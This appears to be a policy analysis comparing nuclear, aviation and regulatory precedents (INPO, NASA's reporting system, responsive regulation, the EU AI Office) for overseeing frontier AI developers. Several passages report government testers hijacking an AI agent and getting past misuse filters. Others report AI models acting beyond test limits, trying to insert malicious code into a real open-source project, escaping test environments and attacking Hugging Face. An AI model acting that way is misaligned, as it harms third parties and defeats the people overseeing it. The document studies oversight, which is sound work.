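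The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the position of US nuclear power companies. A bad accident at any plant could ruin all of them, so each had reason to care how the others ran theirs. Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews and found that safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident had been appalling. Officials told him that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself".

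In 2010, the oil spill commission studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling. INPO then inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other operators who joined for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff respond to simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with known problems. Writing and reviewing the report took up to two more weeks. INPO discouraged checklists because it thought they taught people to tick boxes.

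INPO gave the results to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive but did not publish them. When a visit produced a lesson for other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, met four times a year to discuss trends. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC.

At an annual conference, INPO's president took all 26 chief executives into a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5, so they all knew each other's results. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would shut down. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO praised only the plants that got a 1.

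Insurance added a financial penalty for poor grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, charged well-graded plants less. It could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover. James Ellis, then INPO's president, listed confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates as sources of accountability. INPO kept the grades from the public, but the people who saw them could still hurt an executive's finances and reputation.

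The arrangement could lead to serious consequences, but they took time. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to restart it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

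American nuclear plants became much safer over the following decades. The commission cites a large fall in emergency reactor shutdowns and a sixfold improvement in a measure of workers' radiation exposure since the 1980s, and gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to establish because every plant belonged to it while the NRC also regulated them all. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the companies it inspects can be impartial.

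INPO used to wait two years between assessments. At a March 2026 conference, its president, Robert Willard, said it now monitors plants' performance around the clock, according to the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). He also said that INPO had not been very open with the regulator 13 years earlier but was now much more so. At the same session Michael King, the regulator's head of operations, said INPO had sometimes spotted a plant's performance slipping while the plant still met every legal requirement. This early detection is the main advantage claimed for the partnership over inspection.

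Reactor operators around the world copied the idea after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose member companies send teams of experts to review one another's plants. It works through four regional centres and has no legal power to close a reactor. Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, recalled at the conference that he used to visit China for WANO's Atlanta centre to see how nuclear programmes there were performing. An American government inspector would have had much more trouble getting in. WANO is a closer precedent for AI than INPO because it shows that engineers from rival states can examine one another's dangerous machines. Unlike reactor operators in Georgia and Guangdong, however, AI developers compete with one another for customers.

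### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for sharing such details with other airlines.

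The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System but did not run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the body that could punish them. It gave the job to NASA, the space agency, which also does aviation research and has no power to penalise pilots. The system opened in April 1976.

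NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else involved in a flight describes what went wrong. Two analysts read the report within five working days. Most analysts are former pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without the reporter's name, to an organisation able to fix it. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of submission, and deletes its record of who sent the report. Reports that merit further analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

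The proof of submission can save a reporter from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the agency may still record it, but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit for the job. The reporter must also have gone five years without the FAA finding another violation, and must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

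NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 for the first half of 2025. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Since 1976, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

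Most of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for instance, a representative promised to repaint and enlarge an X on the pavement. NASA cannot order anyone to do anything, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The volume of voluntary reports shows that a great many professionals will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient, though it does not measure how safe flying is.

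An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could take reports from engineers at every developer and warn all of them about problems such as a new way for agents to get out of a test environment. It would have plenty of material, since tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation. An airline pilot's report is hard to trace once the name is removed, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and a competitor could probably guess which one a detailed report came from. The reports would have to describe each failure in enough detail to be useful without revealing the company's methods.

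### What joint testing found and fixed

AI developers already have something like a partnership with the American and British governments. In December 2024, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1, as summarised in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Their work became closer over the following year.

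CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

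AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the collaboration was to continue. OpenAI provided unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports and judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger.

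Anthropic had a similar experience with both institutes. Their testers repeatedly got past the filters it uses to block dangerous requests, and the company patched several weaknesses. It redesigned the safeguard after one attack, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones possible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits deep access for these discoveries. The testers had design documents, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters, and they talked to Anthropic's staff daily at critical times. A yearly inspection based on a list of questions would have found less.

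Nearly all these details come from the companies, which chose what to publish. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work needed in-depth access but sends readers to the companies' websites for the findings, as does NIST. Developers also have strong reasons to fix flaws of this kind, since a hijacked agent harms their customers and the attacker is a common enemy. The 2025 work provides much less evidence of how a developer would respond if its model were found too dangerous to release.

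MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and could still get past the safeguards of every one. It also reports that getting past them took 40 times longer than it once had, so developers had made attackers' work harder.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse, so this was partly the overseer's own accident, and it later changed the security of its tests. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried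 out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

A developer can repair a faulty filter in a day, but nobody knows how to remove a model's tendency to overstep its instructions that quickly. Advocates of partnership see this as a reason for more joint work, since neither the developer nor the overseer has a solution to enforce. The quick repairs of 2025 are therefore also a poor guide to how well partnership would handle loss of control.

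### What rivals can share

Britain and the United States are allies, and the developers whose models they tested together were American. An international partnership would also have to include states that regard each other's AI as a threat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which safety work such states could do together at an acceptable risk.

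The case for partnership has a precedent from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each side was safer if the other used these devices, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Work on AI safety sometimes also makes AI more capable. For example, developers often train a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it better behaved but also more useful. Sharing a technique like that could advance AI everywhere, or help a rival catch up. Cooperation could also expose national secrets or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw, known as a backdoor, in a shared system. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work against these risks.

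| Area | Example | Main risks between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing a training run used | Exposing details of chips and data centres; backdoors that let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bending the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | Using the computers to build dangerous systems; tampering |
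| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack | Revealing secrets; teaching a rival to get more out of its own models |

They conclude that verification methods and protocols are the easier areas, though they do not rule out the others. They base this on reasoning and past cases, since nobody has measured how much a rival gains from joint safety work. They also assess each area as a whole, although the risk varies within it. For example, testing a model for false or biased content reveals far less than testing whether it can attack a power grid.

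Even states that treat each other as suspects would first need their engineers to cooperate on verification tools, because a state is unlikely to trust a monitoring device that its rival designed alone. The American and Soviet governments worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find backdoors in them.

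Confidential incident reporting falls only partly in the easier category. Rivals could agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain without revealing much. A full report on how a model broke into a network would be much more sensitive, because it might also serve as instructions for doing the same. The deep access that AISI and CAISI had in 2025 is in the hardest category, so this work, which has produced the most repairs, is the least likely to include both American and Chinese evaluators.

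Developers can share some defences while their governments keep the underlying secrets. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach with an industry body so that other developers could build their own filters.

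### The regulator in the background

Critics of partnership point out that neither model worked without a regulator. The NRC licenses American nuclear operators, and it shut Peach Bottom down. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA value the protection from penalties only because the FAA can impose them. No AI developer needs an international licence, so an AI partnership might copy the confidentiality of these models without the pressure from a regulator. Even with regulators in place, the two industries' cooperative arrangements did not prevent the Fukushima meltdowns or the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

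The oil spill commission shared much of this concern. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) quotes its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, recommending something like INPO for the oil industry if the government backed it "very strongly". The commission's final report gives two examples of what happens without such backing. In 2004 the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, after the banks had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator left the matter to them. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

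Serious advocates of partnership accept the point and answer that the partner and the regulator can be different bodies. NASA can promise confidentiality because punishment is the FAA's job. An international AI agency could likewise receive reports and send engineers, while home states and large markets such as the European Union kept the power to punish. WANO works roughly this way, alongside national regulators of varying strength and without a world regulator. The arrangement would be weakest where the home state was least willing to act against its own developers.

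Advocates of partnership add that enforcement takes money and time that could be spent on safety. Nieh told the March conference that when he worked at an electricity company, he found that staff had planned nearly a million dollars' worth of work to answer inspectors' questions about things that broke no rule. He thought the money could have made the plant safer. AI developers also have a limited number of people who understand their models, and preparing for inspections takes up time those people could spend looking for unknown flaws.

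The 2025 joint tests are the best evidence that a partnership with AI developers can work without a licensing requirement, but the access was voluntary. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would reportedly not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. A nuclear operator that refused INPO access in this way would have had to justify the refusal to its insurer.

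Governments could apply similar pressure without licensing AI models. Apollo suggests adding deep access for evaluators to the standards governments set for buying AI for high-stakes uses, and to the EU AI Act's criteria for an adequate evaluation. A developer that refused access would then risk losing government contracts or breaking European law. That would not deter a state laboratory with a secret project and no need for customers, but it might keep a commercial developer cooperating when the evaluators' findings became inconvenient.

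## The case for trust that depends on conduct

An overseer dealing with a developer for the first time does not know whether the developer is honest. Under responsive regulation, the overseer does not have to guess, because it starts by cooperating and then adjusts its approach based on the developer's conduct.

The idea comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes. He and Ayres wanted to end a long dispute between people who thought companies obeyed the law only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough.

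### The enforcement pyramid

Their best-known proposal is a series of increasingly severe responses, drawn as a pyramid because the regulator uses the mild ones at the bottom far more often. In their main example, an inspector first tries to persuade a company to fix a problem. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder responses.

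The underlying strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating at once, and forgiving once the cheating stops. It works only under certain conditions. Those listed in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* include suitable sanctions and firms that care enough about future encounters to give up a quick gain.

Braithwaite's fieldwork gave a different reason to begin with persuasion. He found that nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers who saw themselves as responsible people resented inspectors who treated them as crooks, and became less willing to help. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because mine safety directors and head nurses would take them aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. A safety team that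 had lost an argument with an AI company's management might do the same, but only if it thought the overseer could make management reverse its decision.

That is one reason the pyramid needs a severe sanction at the top. Another is that even when obeying costs less than the fine, a company may stall, because negotiating postpones the expense and could end in a better deal. If the regulator responds more harshly to each refusal, the company no longer gains by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore predict that the more severe the final sanction, the more cases the regulator will settle by persuasion.

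Ayres and Braithwaite point to a survey of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the broadcasting tribunal could shut down television stations. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". But the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest, and a regulator that never punishes anyone may be either feared by the companies it regulates or captured by them. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation*, which has the same title as the book, lists later studies that he considers evidence that the approach works, though none of their titles concerns AI.

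Ayres and Braithwaite describe two cases in which persuasion fails. Some companies are so hostile to regulation that they would rather close than comply, so the regulator needs the power to stop them operating. And a company that cares only about money will cheat if it expects to deal with the regulator only once.

### A seat for the public

Cooperation works best when the same officials and companies deal with each other for years, but this also gives the companies time to win the officials over. To guard against this kind of capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a seat in negotiations. One representative for each interest could be enough, as long as rival groups can compete for the seat, so that a representative who became too friendly with the industry could lose the seat.

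*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it underestimates how subtly interest groups influence regulators, and doubts that the book's proposals would make regulation serve the public better. AI adds a practical difficulty. A representative who cannot see a developer's confidential records cannot tell whether the overseer has been too lenient, but every extra person who sees them could leak them.

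The European Union has a weak form of this arrangement. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from a Portuguese AI company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that officials updated the forum on their enforcement work. Hearing about enforcement at a meeting gives members much less influence than they would have in the talks with OpenAI.

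### What good standing is worth

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a formal model of enforcement that depends on past conduct. He wanted to explain why American firms usually obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. He argued that a regulator can get more compliance from a limited budget by dividing firms into two groups. It inspects firms in good standing lightly and moves those it catches breaking the rules to a strict group, with more frequent inspections and larger penalties.

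A simplified version shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a developer in good standing can gain g by breaking a rule. The overseer catches it with probability p. The developer then pays a penalty F and, from the next period on, loses its good standing, which is worth V. Because that loss comes later, the developer multiplies it by a discount factor d, which is close to 1 if it cares a lot about the future and close to 0 if it hardly cares. It complies when

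g ≤ p(F + dV)

With p = 0.1 and F = 100, the penalty alone deters gains of up to 10, as in the basic inspection game. If d = 0.9 and V = 200, the limit rises to 0.1 × (100 + 180) = 28. The overseer can deter a violation almost three times as profitable without more inspections or a higher fine.

Lighter inspection alone won't make good standing worth 200. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, points out that the strict group is no threat to a firm that always complies, because it would not pay fines there either. In practice, inspections take up staff time, so avoiding them is worth something. But most of V has to come from benefits that a compliant developer would lose in the strict group, such as government contracts, quicker approval of new models or the confidence of its customers.

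Harrington's original model has no such benefits, and its results are less reassuring. Firms cheat while they are in good standing and comply in the strict group to get out. Suppose the overseer inspects 10% of the lenient group each period and moves every violator it finds to the strict group without a fine. In the strict group it inspects half the firms each period, fines violators 100 and releases any firm it finds complying. With d = 0.9, a firm in the strict group will spend up to 168 per period on compliance, compared with 50 if it had no prospect of release. But it is in that group only a sixth of the time and cheats the rest.

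Partial compliance may be a good result for a pollution regulator with a small budget, but it would be a poor one for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. Friesen shows that dividing firms into groups has no advantage if the regulator wants them to comply all the time. Friesen also found a cheaper scheme, in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and inspects only that group. This scheme becomes impossible when compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a high rate of it, and both are likely with advanced AI.

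*Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested such a scheme in the laboratory with two inspection groups and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. An overseer should therefore not expect every developer to obey at a gain of 27 and cheat at 29. Harrington's explanation for the high compliance of American firms may also be wrong. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that the environmental regulator tolerated some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI overseer might similarly ignore a developer's late paperwork in exchange for tighter security.

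### Where the scheme breaks

If good standing is worth only 20, the largest gain the overseer can deter falls from 28 to 11.8, barely more than with the fine alone. A state laboratory is probably in this position if it has no customers and its government will fund it whatever an overseer thinks. A company may value its standing highly and still disregard it if it believes that the race to build the most capable AI will be over in a year or two. If standing is again worth 200 but the discount factor is 0.3, the largest gain the overseer can deter is 16.

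As the gain from a violation grows, the reward needed to deter it quickly becomes implausibly large. With the same fine and inspection rate, deterring a violation that gains 150 would require good standing to be worth about 1,556, more than ten times the gain.

An overseer can also weaken its scheme by rewarding good behaviour with smaller penalties. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that where deterrence is already weak, discounts for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable. In the example, halving the fine for a developer with an approved safety programme would lower the limit from 28 to 23. The overseer would do better to keep the fine as it is and reward good conduct with contracts or faster approvals.

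Slow detection does more damage. If the overseer takes five periods longer to discover a violation, the developer discounts both the fine and the loss of standing by five more periods, and the limit falls from 28 to about 16.5. Until the violation is discovered, the developer also keeps the benefits of its good reputation. AI systems can also do harm faster than companies report it. OpenAI's internal alert in July came 11 days after its agents got back online, so if the company had been given two weeks from that alert to report, the overseer would have learned of the attack well after it happened.

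Trust that depends on conduct works worst when a single violation could be catastrophic. Under tit-for-tat, a cheat can exploit the regulator's trust only once before the regulator retaliates. That works well for nursing homes, which can usually put a first offence right. But if a developer's first serious offence is letting a rival state steal a model that can help design weapons, moving the developer to the strict group afterwards achieves little.

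A clean record is also weaker evidence about an AI developer than about most companies. A nursing home with a good record will probably look after its residents next year much as it did this year. An AI developer earns its record with one model and then trains a more capable one, which may be dangerous in ways the old one was not. Its past conduct is evidence that it will tell the truth and follow instructions, but very weak evidence that its next model will be safe. The overseer therefore needs to set a minimum level of scrutiny based on what the model can do, and apply it to every developer, however good its record.

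### Europe's pyramid

The European Union has come closest to building an enforcement pyramid for AI developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three such powers:

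1. The AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access that may include the source code.
3. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to deal with a systemic risk, make the promise legally binding and close the case.

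Developers can begin to earn good standing by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Christoph writes that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and must answer in greater detail.

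In Harrington's terms, this makes V fairly small, because a company as large as Meta can handle the extra paperwork. A signature is also a promise, which is weak evidence of how a company behaves. OpenAI had signed the code before its models attacked Hugging Face.

The Commission has paid more attention to conduct since its powers took effect on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and describes the supervision before then as "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no questions about security because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also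 questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request will get a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

OpenAI and Anthropic still faced scrutiny after signing the code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

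The AI Office proceeded as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It talked first, found the answers inadequate and then used a formal power. Four months after its powers took effect, though, it was still using the mildest of them, the request for information. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to give plenty of warning before each step, but the nursing home inspectors they write about dealt with homes that changed little between visits, whereas an AI company may release several new models while the AI Office reads its answers.

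The pyramid may also have a gap where OpenAI's failure occurred. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Act does not cover them, the Commission could fine a developer for poor paperwork on a finished product but not for losing control of an unreleased model.

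The AI Office is short of people to check what developers tell it. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power. An overseer can respond only to conduct it knows about, so trust that depends on conduct requires much of the verification that advocates of inspection want.

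### Graded audits and a power to block

An overseer could vary the depth of its checks as well as its penalties. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published a paper on auditing the most advanced developers. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 resembles the outside tests that developers already commission, in which testers have limited time and access. Level 4 checks would be continuous and designed to withstand deception, so that states could rely on them in a treaty.

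The levels grade audits rather than developers, but an overseer could link them to conduct. A developer would stay at a lower level while its statements proved accurate and move to a higher one if it misled its auditors. But a shallow audit, like the IAEA's routine visits to Iraq, may not detect the deception that would justify a deeper one. Random deep audits of developers with good records would help, for the same reason random workplace inspections do.

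Anthropic proposed a fuller system in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments should regulate advanced AI as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's detailed framework (2026) covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

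Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would write, publish and follow its own safety framework and certify every year that it had done so. This resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state approves and then enforces them. Anthropic's proposal leaves out the approval, so a developer could set itself an easy standard and meet it.

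The main protection against easy standards is an independent evaluator, who would read the developer's unredacted risk reports, question its staff and publish a review. The evaluator could criticise the developer openly but could not reveal confidential details. Because companies might seek out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. That rule would have prevented OpenAI from picking its own reviewers in July.

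Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue, as in a pyramid. The agency could also act against a developer that skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. These are all failures of conduct, but under one of Anthropic's options the agency could also step in when the developer or its evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

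Anthropic's proposal would hold all models of equal capability to the same standards, partly to stop a government from favouring companies it likes. A developer with a good record would therefore get no lighter treatment, so the agency would give up the rewards that raise V in Harrington's model and have to rely mostly on penalties.

Anthropic is also writing rules for itself and its competitors. The size thresholds spare small companies, but they would also exempt a small developer that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary. It is less definite about the power to block than about testing. It sets out a range of options and says that legislators could begin with a lighter version.

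### Using the strongest sanction

Critics of responsive regulation doubt that an overseer would dare to use its most severe sanction. Recalling a leading AI model would disrupt every business that depends on it, and the developer knows this. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would also have to consider Washington's reaction. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Soares reports, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

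Ayres and Braithwaite agree that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air has no credible response to minor offences. They propose adding milder sanctions so that the regulator always has a proportionate response. Governments do occasionally impose the most drastic sanction first, as the June shutdown of two American models showed. But Rasser complained that the United States had no option in that case between inaction and a shutdown.

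One of Anthropic's suggestions would fill part of that space. The agency could forbid a developer to release more advanced models until it had corrected its violations. Customers would keep the models they already used, so the order would do far less damage than a recall. It would still hurt a company whose rivals were about to release something better. The developer could still use a new model internally unless the agency banned that as well.

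The overseer can also make a developer take part in its own punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the American financial regulator persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers. The companies agreed because the alternative was worse, and the lawyers reported publicly on the misconduct and on which managers should lose their jobs. An AI overseer could make a developer pay for an investigator whom the overseer chose and whose inquiry covered the whole incident, instead of the one week that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

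The best way to keep regulators from being too timid to use the most serious sanctions may be to decide in advance when those sanctions apply. The most severe regime that Ayres and Braithwaite describe leaves the regulator no discretion over punishment, which they compare to an army burning the bridges behind it. Automatic penalties are crude, so they suit clear violations, such as refusing an evaluator access, but not cases where the regulator must judge whether a model is too dangerous. For those cases, Anthropic suggests that the agency could impose an emergency restriction that expires unless a court upholds it. Officials may be more willing to act on incomplete evidence if a mistaken restriction will expire on its own.

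The first months of enforcement matter because developers are learning what to expect. Christoph draws a hopeful comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect. None of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. If so, a regulator can gain credibility through investigations, in the middle of the pyramid, before it has used the penalties at the top.

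An international agency would have a harder time imposing severe sanctions, because it would depend on its member states to carry them out. Each government would be tempted to make an exception for its own developers. States would be more likely to agree to automatic consequences early, before anyone knew whose developer would face them first.

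## Do developers share the overseer's interest in safety?

An overseer needs severe sanctions only if some developers would otherwise break the rules on purpose. A developer that wants to be safe but misunderstands a rule, or lacks the skill to follow it, needs help more than punishment. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations debated much the same question about states.

### Why states break treaties

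*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally try to keep the agreements they sign. No state has to join a treaty, and those that join have usually negotiated terms they can accept. Officials then follow the rules largely out of routine. They don't have time to reassess whether every obligation is worth keeping, and an official who proposed an outright violation would have to persuade many colleagues.

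Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove with statistics that states tend to comply with treaties. In their example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, a record that is hard to turn into a compliance rate. They also think that states often break treaties without having decided to. The text may be unclear, the government may lack money or expertise, or conditions may have changed faster than it could adapt. Sanctions are expensive and difficult to organise, so states rarely use them. Scholars who share this view, known as the managerial school, would rather settle disputes over what the rules mean, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct more visible than impose sanctions.

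Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but think this proves little, because states can choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and by that measure several famous treaties were shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let nuclear arsenals grow by 50% to 70%, roughly as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

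Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. In the enforcement school's model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each can punish the other for cheating only by raising its own tariffs again. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

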